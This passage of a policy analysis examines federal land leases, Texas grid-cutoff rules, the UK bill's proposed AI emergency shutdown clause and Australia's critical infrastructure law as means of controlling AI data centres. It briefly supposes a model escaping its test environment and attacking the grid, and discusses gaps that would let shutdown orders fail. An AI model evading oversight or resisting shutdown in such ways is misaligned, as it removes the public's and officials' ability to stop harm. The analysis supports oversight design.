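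The part of AI Now's proposal that is useful for AI safety is its legal form. The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress broad power over federal land, so Congress could write conditions into a statute. A new president could not remove those conditions with a sentence in an executive order, the way Trump removed Biden's.

### What a landlord can demand

Unlike CISA, a department that can lease land already has much of what it needs to set binding security terms, because the tenant agrees to them. It can choose among bidders, enter the property, refuse a subtenant and insist on knowing who the investors are. It can also ask for things a safety regulator could rarely require, such as the access for government users and the spare computing for small firms in Biden's lease.

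The department's power as landlord has limits. It still needs a law that lets it lease the land for that purpose. It can bind only those who sign, and it loses much of its leverage when the company moves a model to a data center elsewhere. Its strongest remedy, ending the lease, is hard to use. If the government had ended the lease at Oak Ridge, it could have required the tenant to demolish its buildings and restore the land at its own cost. A company would take that threat seriously, but few officials would carry it out over a late report or a lapse in staff screening. Graduated penalties, like those Biden wanted in regulations, would be more credible.

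The government also can't ask for more than the land is worth to the developer. The main attraction of federal land is freedom from local zoning, and a site may offer little else. At the Idaho laboratory, the Energy Department offered about 100,000 acres but no electricity, water rights or fiber connection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. A company that finds a county willing to approve its project may prefer to buy farmland there.

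### How many projects use federal land

So far, federal land plays a small part in the construction boom. Paducah and Savannah River together would come to about 3.8 GW, roughly 8% of the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need by 2028. The Energy Department does not expect construction at Paducah to finish until 2031. The department's site at Portsmouth, Ohio, would add to the total. The Pennsylvania utility PPL alone had more than three times the Paducah and Savannah River total in advanced planning.

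Interest in building data centers on land run by the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management is growing. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes much of this development, tracks applications in its *BLM Data Center Tracker* (2026). In October the group counted 35 active cases in six Western states, 17 of which appeared to be data center campuses, according to EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026). The cases cover more than 24,000 acres, but many may never lead to a campus, since applying costs far less than building one.

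The bureau gave its first approval in June 2026, when it amended an existing right-of-way to let a company replace a planned solar farm near Boulder City, Nevada, with an 80-acre data center. Boulder City had already voted against having the project on city land. In September, an Interior Department judge froze the approval, finding that the bureau had probably acted arbitrarily in treating the two projects as much the same. The bureau then asked for the approval to be set aside. Groetzinger (2026), writing for the Center for Western Priorities, argues in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that the bureau should use leases for commercial projects like this, not rights-of-way. The law governing rights-of-way lists uses such as pipelines and roads, and a data center would probably have to qualify as another facility "in the public interest". Security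 terms would also be easier to include in a lease.

These totals may understate what a landlord could achieve, because the most advanced models will probably be trained in a few places. Anthropic expects a single training run to need a 5 GW data center in 2028, and estimates that frontier training will take 20 to 25 GW in total, spread over several locations. If two or three of those sites were on federal land, security terms in their leases would cover a substantial share of frontier training, even if nearly every other data center were on private land.

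## Grid connection in Texas and under federal rules

Most AI data centers will stand on private land, so the government cannot set conditions on them through a lease, but nearly all of them need a grid connection. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, a big new data center cannot connect until its utility is able to cut it off in a power emergency. The bill had broad support even though Texas courts data centers, passing the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25.

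Texas legislators were thinking about the grid, not AI, but the state has had to settle some practical questions that a shutdown power for AI would also raise, such as who gives the order and what happens if the facility has its own generators.

### What Texas asks for before connecting a data center

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that handles about 90% of the state's electricity demand, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises it. Senate Bill 6 required the commission to write connection standards for any new or expanded site in ERCOT's region with a total load above 75 MW. The commission may lower that threshold but not raise it. The standards would apply to the 500 MW campus if it were built in ERCOT's region.

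The operator must show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site. It must disclose any similar request it is pursuing elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop or change this one. It must also describe any backup generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand but can't export power, and the utility passes that information to ERCOT.

The operator must also pay a study fee and make a financial commitment toward the power lines it will need, for example by posting a deposit for each megawatt. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that legislators wanted to keep other customers from paying for lines that end up unused.

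In March 2026 the commission proposed an additional nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for the example campus. When it adopted the rules on September 18, it dropped that fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The study fee is now a flat $100,000, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). That is the lowest amount the statute allows. A project can fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

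The commission could be this lenient because the legislature had left it discretion over fees and deadlines. It had no such discretion over the emergency cutoff, which the statute requires. A duty is more likely to survive industry lobbying if it is written into the statute, as the cutoff was.

### The cutoff and its exemptions

The utility must have a plan for cutting the load of each customer connected at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance lines. A 500 MW campus would connect at this voltage. The utility must install any equipment the plan needs before the customer connects. The statute does not specify the equipment, but a circuit breaker that the utility can open remotely would be an obvious choice. The duty covers loads that connect after December 31, 2025, including those below the 75 MW threshold.

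The law exempts "critical load" industrial customers and natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical, so critical status removes a duty here. A federal listing would not exempt a data center, because Texas uses its own definitions, but an operator whose site had just become critical infrastructure could plausibly ask the state for the same treatment. This is a risk for people who want designation to bring a shutdown duty, since a government that calls a facility critical usually wants to keep it running.

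Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT a series of ways to reduce large loads.

| Measure | Whom it covers | When ERCOT can use it | What the data center does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reduction | Customers of 75 MW or more that volunteer | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Reduces its load until the alert ends or it can safely resume |
| Backup order | New sites above 75 MW with generators for at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the help it can buy in the market | Starts its generators or reduces its load |
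| Firm load shed | Most customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025 | When ERCOT has to order blackouts | Loses some or all of its grid power |

### One order, from ERCOT to the server hall

Suppose the campus has opened and a winter storm knocks out several power plants. ERCOT first buys whatever extra supply and voluntary reductions it can. It may also warn large customers with generators that an order could follow. If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT directs the local utility to make those customers either start their generators or draw less power. The utility then contacts the campus operator, and the AI developer, as a tenant, would hear from the operator.

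If this doesn't save enough power, ERCOT tells utilities to begin firm load shed, which means cutting off customers who have paid for uninterrupted service. The utility should confer with the campus where feasible to coordinate the reduction, but it can disconnect the campus without the campus operator's consent.

If the campus has no generators, losing power to part of it would usually halt the whole training run, because thousands of chips train one model in step with one another. The developer would lose whatever the chips had computed since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. That might be a few minutes' or a few hours' work, depending on how often it saves. When the power returned, the developer would resume from the checkpoint. With some warning, it could save a new checkpoint before the outage and lose almost nothing.

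The effect on a live AI service would be even smaller. The developer would send users' requests to other data centers running the same model, and users might notice slower answers, or error messages if those sites were full. The model's weights would still be on the campus's storage drives.

A partial cut leaves the company with even more control. If the utility asks the campus to cut its load from 500 MW to 200 MW, the operator and developer decide which computers to turn off. They might pause a training run and keep serving paying customers, or do the reverse. The utility needs only the 300 MW reduction, so it has no reason to care which model is shut off.

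### Generators keep the models running

Texas allows the campus to run on its own power. The backup order explicitly allows generation as an alternative to using less electricity, and the firm load shed provision does not prohibit it. A campus with enough generators would run on batteries while the engines started, and the people using its models might not notice.

Fuel is the main practical limit on how long a data center can run on its own generators. Pollution rules also limit it, because Senate Bill 6 does not exempt data centers from their emissions limits. Diesel generators suit short emergencies. A campus that runs gas turbines every day could continue much longer if its gas supply held up.

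Data centers that connect beside an existing power plant face a separate review. The commission can approve the arrangement, reject it or impose "reasonable conditions" to keep the grid reliable, which may include reducing load during certain events. If the commission does not decide within 60 days of receiving ERCOT's study, the arrangement goes ahead. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that it reduce its load quickly in grid emergencies. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggested that the order could become a template for similar projects.

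### When data centers disconnect themselves

Grid operators also worry about data centers that disconnect without being ordered to. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centers using about 1,500 MW, as much as three of the example campuses, automatically switched to backup power at nearly the same time. Losing so much demand at once can be as disruptive as losing a power plant, because generators suddenly produce more than customers use.

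Data centers have sensitive equipment, so their protection systems disconnect them from the grid within milliseconds of detecting a disturbance, and one large site can trip others nearby (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). An executive at ON.energy, which sells backup power systems, told Webb that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas could black out the whole region. ERCOT shares this concern, though the executive's company profits from it.

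The Texas commission voted 5 to 0 on July 9, 2026 to require data centers and cryptocurrency mines to stay connected during temporary disturbances. The rules apply to sites that received ERCOT's approval to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025. A site that trips offline may be ordered to disconnect.

The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, expects its members to pay between $500,000 and $1 million per megawatt to comply, though it has an interest in a high figure. At that rate, the example campus would pay $250 million to $500 million, at least an eighth of the American Security Project's $2 billion estimate for defending AI computing nationwide. Texas was willing to impose costs on this scale in exchange for a connection, and basic security for model weights might cost a company much less.

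Data center and industrial groups object that ERCOT has no authority to regulate electricity customers and that the commission should have written the rules itself. Commission staff answered that rules on a building's wiring affect homeowners without regulating them. That argument would be much harder to make for an AI safety condition, because a model's behavior is not part of a data center's electrical equipment.

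The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes reliability standards for the US grid, is working on the same problem nationally. According to the *Large Load Update* from Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, NERC sent grid planners and operators an alert in September 2025 about how they study and connect large loads, with answers due in January 2026. NERC then issued an Essential Action Alert, its most serious kind, about computing loads. This alert recommends precautions and collects information on current practice, with answers due on August 3, 2026.

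NERC's most important proposal is to register large computing loads. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* reports that NERC has drafted registration criteria and new reliability requirements, and was reviewing a first round of comments in mid-2026. NERC's mandatory standards, including its security standards for the grid, bind only registered companies. Registration would therefore impose duties, which the federal list of critical infrastructure sectors does not, but those duties would concern electricity. NERC also wants accurate data on how data centers perform. Such data might show that a campus was running at full power, but not which model it was training.

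### Faster connection for loads that can turn down

Many data center companies would accept occasional cuts to their power supply if they could connect sooner. A utility that must serve a 500 MW campus on the worst day of the year may need new lines and power plants first. If the campus agrees to reduce its draw on such days, the utility may be able to connect it years earlier.

Texas is developing several routes of this kind. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) describes "Provisional Controllable Load Resources", whose power use ERCOT can reduce, and "Self-Limiting Facilities", which bring their own generation and cap what they take from the grid. Another bill in the Texas Legislature proposed faster processing for flexible loads and would allow studies to assume that their service was interruptible.

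Outside Texas, the rules mostly come from regional grid operators and utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, but Texas's main grid is largely separate from its neighbors' and so mostly outside FERC's control. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to write regulations for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The department proposed a 20 MW threshold, much lower than Texas's, and suggested faster studies for loads that agree to curtailment.

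FERC considered the proposal in docket RM26-4, which drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. In April 2026 it postponed its decision and promised "quick, efficient and legally durable" action in June, according to Mondaq's *FERC to Act on Large Load Interconnection Docket in June* (2026).

On June 18 FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It found preliminarily that their rules may be unjust and unreasonable because they do not adequately address large loads, and gave the operators 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders do not themselves change any operator's rules. The Trump administration had suggested uniform national rules, but FERC chose to work region by region. Analysts in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator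 Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) say this approach protects FERC for now from lawsuits over the extent of its authority.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, lets a customer connect before the grid can serve its full load at all times, as long as the customer accepts interruptions in the meantime. FERC approved the proposal for this route, called Conditional High Impact Large Load, in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

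This resembles the bargain some people want for AI safety, in which a company gets its connection sooner and accepts a duty it would otherwise have avoided. But the duty is easy to meet for a company that already owns generators, because it can give up grid power for a few hours and keep computing. Its willingness to do that is weak evidence of whether it would let the government stop a training run.

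Companies also contest the terms. In August 2026, the trade news outlet Utility Dive (2026) reported that Microsoft had complained to FERC about the agreements for serving its planned data centers in Wisconsin. Another company accused an Illinois utility of using its monopoly power to block a project. A utility that added AI safety terms to such an agreement could expect a similar dispute.

### The governor's audit

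Texas has used grid access to demand information that has little to do with electricity. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott halted new data center connections while ERCOT audited the projects waiting for them. Companies must disclose information including their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). Any project that does not comply "must be denied" a connection, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

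The audit addresses a real problem with the queue. Companies had asked to connect about 474 GW, more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand, and many of the requests are probably speculative or duplicates. But the audit's questions about ownership and water go beyond what ERCOT needs to find the duplicates.

The timing gave the governor a lot of leverage. Utility Dive reported that 17 large projects, mostly data centers, had passed every step except ERCOT's final approval to start drawing power. Together they would eventually use about 6.6 GW. A company at that stage has probably bought its land and much of its equipment, so refusing to answer a questionnaire would be very expensive. ERCOT plans to file its findings on December 10, 2026.

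Abbott's directive is better evidence than Senate Bill 6 that a grid connection can carry duties unrelated to the grid. So far, though, the directive requires only disclosure, and it is a governor's letter, which a successor could withdraw. Officials could use a similar audit to ask who has access to a developer's model weights. Denying a connection over an unsatisfactory answer would be a much bigger step.

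Cities might have some room to go further. Senate Bill 6 preserves the right of city-owned utilities and electric cooperatives to set additional "electric service requirements" for large customers. These utilities could require more backup power or better metering, but they could hardly describe testing an AI model as an electric service requirement.

### Using the switch in an AI emergency

An official who needed to stop a dangerous model on the Texas campus would find part of the work already done. The utility would have a way to cut the power, and ERCOT and the utilities would have a chain of command they use in real emergencies. ERCOT would also know about the campus's generators if they were large enough.

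*Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.077* (2021) also requires ERCOT and the commission to hold at least one load-shedding exercise each summer and each winter. After a real load-shedding event, the commission can examine whether each utility followed its plan.

These preparations are limited. The exercises can be tabletop discussions. The law covers participation by power generators and utilities but not by their customers, so a data center's staff may never have rehearsed a cutoff. Senate Bill 6 requires the equipment to be in place before a campus connects but has no provision for testing it.

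The biggest gap is in deciding when to cut power. ERCOT can measure an electricity shortage and act on it, but it has no expertise in judging whether a model has escaped its developer's control or is helping someone attack a hospital. Someone else would have to make that judgment, under a definition that Texas law does not yet contain. Senate Bill 6 also gives nobody the power to order a cutoff because of what an AI system is doing. The legislature could try to create that power, though there are limits on what an energy regulator may require.

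Even with a trigger and a legal power to use it, the switch would cut only the grid supply. An order to stop the computers would also have to cover the generators and batteries, which the utility does not control, so it would need to bind the operator directly. Even then, it would not cover copies of the model in other data centers.

Someone trying to contain a dangerous model might also want several campuses off within seconds, but the ride-through rules exist because losing that much load at once can cause a blackout. Any plan for a large AI shutdown would need to include ERCOT, so that it could reduce generation as the campuses powered down. A delay of some minutes would matter little for a training run but could matter a great deal if the model was already attacking other systems.

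For a single campus, requiring the operator to cut all power to particular server halls within a fixed time, including power from generators, would be more useful than the utility's switch. The switch could serve as a fallback if the operator refused, but a determined operator could start its generators.

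## Britain: designated data centres and the proposed shutdown power

Texas can cut a data center's grid supply, but no Texas law lets anyone do so because of what an AI system is doing. In Britain, a cross-party group of MPs tried to create that power through new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practice using it.

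By then British data centers had been critical infrastructure for almost two years, but that status had not imposed any duties on them.

### The 2024 designation

The British government designated data centers "critical national infrastructure" on September 12, 2024, the first addition to the list since space and defense in 2015. It promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. Adding a sector to the list cannot oblige operators to do anything, because the list is government policy with no statute behind it.

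The designation was partly a signal to investors. On the same day, ministers welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data center in Hertfordshire.

Binding rules needed an Act of Parliament. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) set out the technology ministry's plans that April, and the ministry introduced the Bill in November, fourteen months after the designation. The Bill adds data centres to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and some digital services. Its duties do not depend on the designation, so a future government's decision to take data centres off the critical list would not affect them.

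### What the Bill asks of an operator

The Bill applies to data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data center only for its own use. Rated IT load is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. Both thresholds are well below the 75 MW in Texas's connection rules, and the 500 MW campus would far exceed both.

An operator would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to its networks and systems. It would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a full report within 72 hours, and warn customers the incident is likely to harm. The technology ministry and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would jointly oversee data centres. A serious breach of these duties could bring a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of the operator's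 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties will not all start when the Bill becomes law. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, notes that many of the main changes need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

Unlike the American sector list, the Bill would impose security and monitoring obligations on data centers, but neither fits AI models well. The regulations define security to include the confidentiality of stored data, so the theft of model weights from an operator's own systems could count as a breach. On the example campus, however, the developer would control the machines that store the weights, and it might have no duty under the Bill.

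Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's category of digital services includes chatbots and large language models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The Bill counts an event as a data center incident even if it only "could have had" a significant impact. An amendment in the same list, from Baroness Neville-Jones, would delete those words and spare operators from reporting many events that had no significant impact. But these near misses may be the most useful AI incidents to report, because regulators can learn from them before anybody is hurt.

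### Directions for national security

Part 4 of the Bill lets the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, direct a regulated company to take particular steps if a cyber threat to its systems endangers national security, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. The steps must be necessary and proportionate. A company that disobeys could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The power resembles one in British telecoms security law.

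When the government introduced the Bill, it cited isolating high-risk systems as an example of what it might order. A minister could therefore probably already use Part 4 to make an operator disconnect a compromised server hall. It is less clear that the power would extend to closing an entire data centre, or to stopping a model that was working normally while someone used it to attack others.

Parliament might not see every direction. In committee, the minister said yes when asked whether some parliamentary mechanism could scrutinize even redacted directions. A more guarded letter of February 19, 2026 said the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, but could use other forms of scrutiny where national security prevented it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

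### New clause 12 and its definition of an emergency

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on new clause 12. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". It did not require them to do so, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

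To order a shutdown, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The clause covers both a hacker using an AI tool and an AI system acting on its own. "Catastrophic risk" means a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. An AI-assisted ransomware attack that closed hospitals across a region could qualify even if nobody died.

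In other ways the definition is narrow. If a model gave someone instructions for making a biological weapon, the danger could be enormous, but no network would have been compromised, so the minister could not act. The minister also could not act on a worrying test result before anything had gone wrong.

The clause also has a gap that probably matters more to people worried about losing control of AI. It applies to systems "used or deployed by a data centre", which it defines as making a system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model that a developer was still training, or used only among its own staff, would probably not meet that definition. If such a model escaped its test environment and attacked the electricity grid, the minister might not be able to use the shutdown power.

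### Equipment, drills and restarting

The clause allowed for shutting down both facilities and models. Closing a facility is easier, since the operator controls the power. Stopping one model could be difficult for an operator that only rents out halls, because it may not know which model is running on which machines. It could cut off the tenant's halls, but that would stop everything else the tenant was running there. A cloud company that manages the servers could target one model more precisely.

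If ministers made the regulations, they would have to require operators of data centers used for AI to have the technical equipment to comply with an order and a secure communication channel for the minister to use. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises to ensure that they could receive an order safely and carry it out.

The rehearsal requirement is the most valuable part of the proposal. The mandatory exercises in Texas don't cover the data centres' own staff. Under new clause 12, the night manager of the British campus would have rehearsed the minister's call and would presumably know how to keep the backup generators from starting. Ministers could perhaps use Part 4 to order a shutdown, but the order would take much longer to have any effect if the company had never practised for it.

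An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit an offense. If that happened, or if the Secretary of State reasonably believed it was about to, the minister or an appointee could close premises, turn off systems or take any other action needed to control the risk. The offense is tied to the preparations, and the clause does not expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown order, so the regulations would have had to add that.

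After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence before the data centre could resume work. The clause does not specify who decides whether those measures are good enough. A developer losing millions of pounds a day would push for a quick decision, so the regulations would need to name someone with the power to refuse permission to restart.

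### Parliament, the courts and planning permission

The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days of giving an order, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause has no exception for secrecy, which makes it stricter than the government's promise about Part 4 directions.

Protection for companies is weaker. The clause refers to a right to apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, impose new ones or order compensation. But the minister has to tell a company about that right only after officials have stepped in directly, for example by closing its premises. A company that obeyed the order at once would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a government decision, and the clause does not provide for compensating it. This is a poor incentive, because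 a company that cooperates has fewer stated rights than one that resists.

The clause would also require the Secretary of State to publish guidance on how planning authorities, licensing authorities and other public bodies could use their existing powers to help bring about compliance. Those bodies would have to "have regard to" the guidance, which in English law means they must take it into account but may depart from it for good reason.

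If the campus operator applied to the local council for planning permission, the guidance might suggest that the council ask for drawings of the isolation switches, or make installing the switches a condition of opening the site. The council could not invent new powers for this purpose, and English planning conditions must be relevant to planning, so a requirement to submit the AI models for testing would probably fail.

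New clause 12 would apply the shutdown duty to every operator the regulations covered, and the planning authority would only help to enforce it. An operator could not avoid the duty by choosing a different site in Britain. Under President Biden's lease, by contrast, the company took on security duties in exchange for land. Of the proposals so far, new clause 12 comes closest to linking an AI shutdown duty to ordinary building permits.

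Finally, the government would have to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that can escape human oversight. The provision describes a group of dangerous systems "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", which tells officials what to report on but doesn't settle what the term means. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence, which is a stretch.

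### From the Commons to the Lords

The Commons passed the Bill on June 16, 2026 without new clause 12. The government had enough votes to block additions. MPs rejected another new clause, which would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister defended the narrow scope of the 2018 regulations, which the Bill updates, by saying "We regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief.

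Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then tabled a revised version in the Lords. It fixed several of the weaknesses in Sobel's text.

| | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems a minister could shut down | Those "used or deployed by a data centre" and widely available in the UK or supplied to essential services | Any system widely available in the UK or supplied to essential services |
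| Emergency caused by an unreleased model | Probably not covered | Covered if the model operates from a data center |
| Who must install equipment and hold drills | Data center operators | Operators and AI providers |
| Penalty for failing to prepare | An offense with no stated sentence | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Review before restarting | Data centers | Operators and AI providers |

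An "AI provider" here means anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale, so a developer renting halls on the campus would have its own duty to be ready for a shutdown. A minister could not close a data center abroad, where the same model might be running. The minister could stop an unreleased model only by closing the whole data center, because the power over individual systems covers only those already in wide use.

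The revision also contains a drafting error. The passage on written notice and the High Court refers to subsection (6), which used to contain the power to close premises but, after renumbering, sets out the prison sentences. Read literally, the passage would not entitle a company to the intended notice if officials closed its premises. The error would be easy to correct.

The UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists Lords committee sittings on September 1 and 3. The committee was a Grand Committee, which does not hold votes, so one objection blocks an amendment. Peers use these sittings mainly to draw out the government's position before the report stage, which comes next and where they can vote.

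### What ministers offered instead

The government's position shifted. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Ministers had also proposed late amendments that would let them restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026).

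On October 12 the government went further, announcing in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect essential services from AI-related risks. These include loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses. Officials were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The announcement does not mention a shutdown power.

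A government amendment followed on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to come. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalize those that refused.

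The clause would use the Bill's existing category of "critical supplier", a company on which a regulated business depends. If an energy company or a data center uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier and so come under the Bill. Smith is hostile to the clause, but the account of how it works is plausible, and the mechanism is cleverer than new clause 12's. It would reach the developer through its customers, wherever its computers are, and would do more for outside testing than anything in Sobel's text, but it would not obviously help an official who needed to stop a model immediately.

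Peers were due to debate the clause on Monday, October 26, at what Smith calls the last substantive stage for amendments. The Commons would also have to agree to any change the Lords made to the Bill.

### Objections to a kill switch

Kelly (2026), a technology journalist, collected industry reaction to the peers' proposal in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The main complaint was that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. These critics welcomed the effort to protect national security but wanted more done about digital sovereignty, meaning Britain's control over the technology it depends on. In the June debate, an MP said that most of the central government's cloud computing was with two American companies, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The critics have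 a fair point about Britain's position, but it isn't an argument against being able to switch off a data centre in Britain.

Smith makes a more damaging objection, although it is aimed at the government's clause. Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models and needs quick access to American and Chinese ones, partly to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers do. If the rules become burdensome, developers may release their models in Britain later or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened before the new clause existed, so they don't show how much more delay it would cause.

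Data centers are critical infrastructure because hospitals, banks and government offices depend on them, so a minister who closed one to stop an AI system might also cause the kind of disruption that new clause 12 defines as catastrophic. The clause did not require the minister to weigh that disruption against the harm from the AI system, or to try the narrower order before the broader one. Its drills would at least have shown operators which customers would lose service. A campus that only trains AI models would be much easier to close than a shared site in London.

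### AI Growth Zones

While Parliament debated duties for data centres, the government was granting them privileges under a separate policy, AI Growth Zones. It announced the policy in January 2025, starting with a zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, and has since named zones in North East England, Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It asked applicants for sites that could get at least 500 MW of power by 2030, which is the size of the example campus.

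Companies in a zone get help with planning permission and with connecting to the grid sooner. In November 2025 the government added electricity discounts for zones in areas with plentiful generation, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At full load all year, the example campus would save about £105 million.

The zones' published terms cover power, land, how soon construction could start and money for the local area. They do not require companies to protect model weights, admit evaluators or install a shutdown mechanism, and no other security condition is known. The Bill's duties and the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block sensitive takeovers or attach terms to them, would apply to a data center in a zone just as they would elsewhere in Britain.

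The electricity discount would be the best place to add a condition, because the government could withhold the discount for a single year from an operator that skipped its shutdown drills. As with federal leases in the United States, the threat of this smaller penalty would be more believable than a threat to close the site.

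## Australia: critical infrastructure law with power to intervene

Australia already has something close to what the British MPs wanted. Since December 2021, the Minister for Home Affairs has been able to authorise orders requiring a company to take specific steps in an emergency, and to bring in the country's signals intelligence agency if the company can't or won't act. The power comes from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act), which Parliament did not write with AI in mind. The Act also imposes everyday duties on the companies it covers.

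### How data centers came under the Act

At first the Act placed duties only on certain companies in electricity, gas, water and ports. The Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* set out a plan to add other sectors, including data storage and processing. Parliament added them in the *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*.

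A company in a listed sector may own assets that are not critical. Under section 12F, a data center is critical if a commercial provider uses it wholly or mainly to serve a government, or to handle "business critical data" for another critical asset such as a bank. That data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. The second test applies only if the provider knows it is handling such data, so its critical customers have to tell it.

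This test works badly for AI. The 500 MW campus might not qualify if it were outside Sydney and its only tenant trained models there, but a small server hall holding a bank's customer records would.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper, proposes a size test instead. The suggested threshold, influenced by the British Bill, is 1 MW of rated IT load. Commercial sites typically run from about 15 MW to well over 100 MW, so most would qualify.

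The size test, however, is meant for shared or rented sites and would exclude systems that a company uses solely for itself. A developer that trained only its own models on its own campus might fall outside the test, whereas Britain would apply its 10 MW threshold to such a site. The department also proposes a separate test for large cloud and hosting services, which would exclude ordinary software licensing. It's unclear whether selling access to an AI model would count as a cloud service or as software licensing.

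### What the status requires

An operator of a critical data center must register it with the government. It must also report changes to the registered information, according to the *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025) from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), the part of Home Affairs that runs the scheme. The operator must report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours of learning of it, and less serious ones within 72 hours. It also needs a written risk management program covering cyberattacks, untrustworthy staff, suppliers and physical hazards, and its board must approve an annual report on the program. Some hosting companies that the government has already certified to hold sensitive data are exempt from the program.

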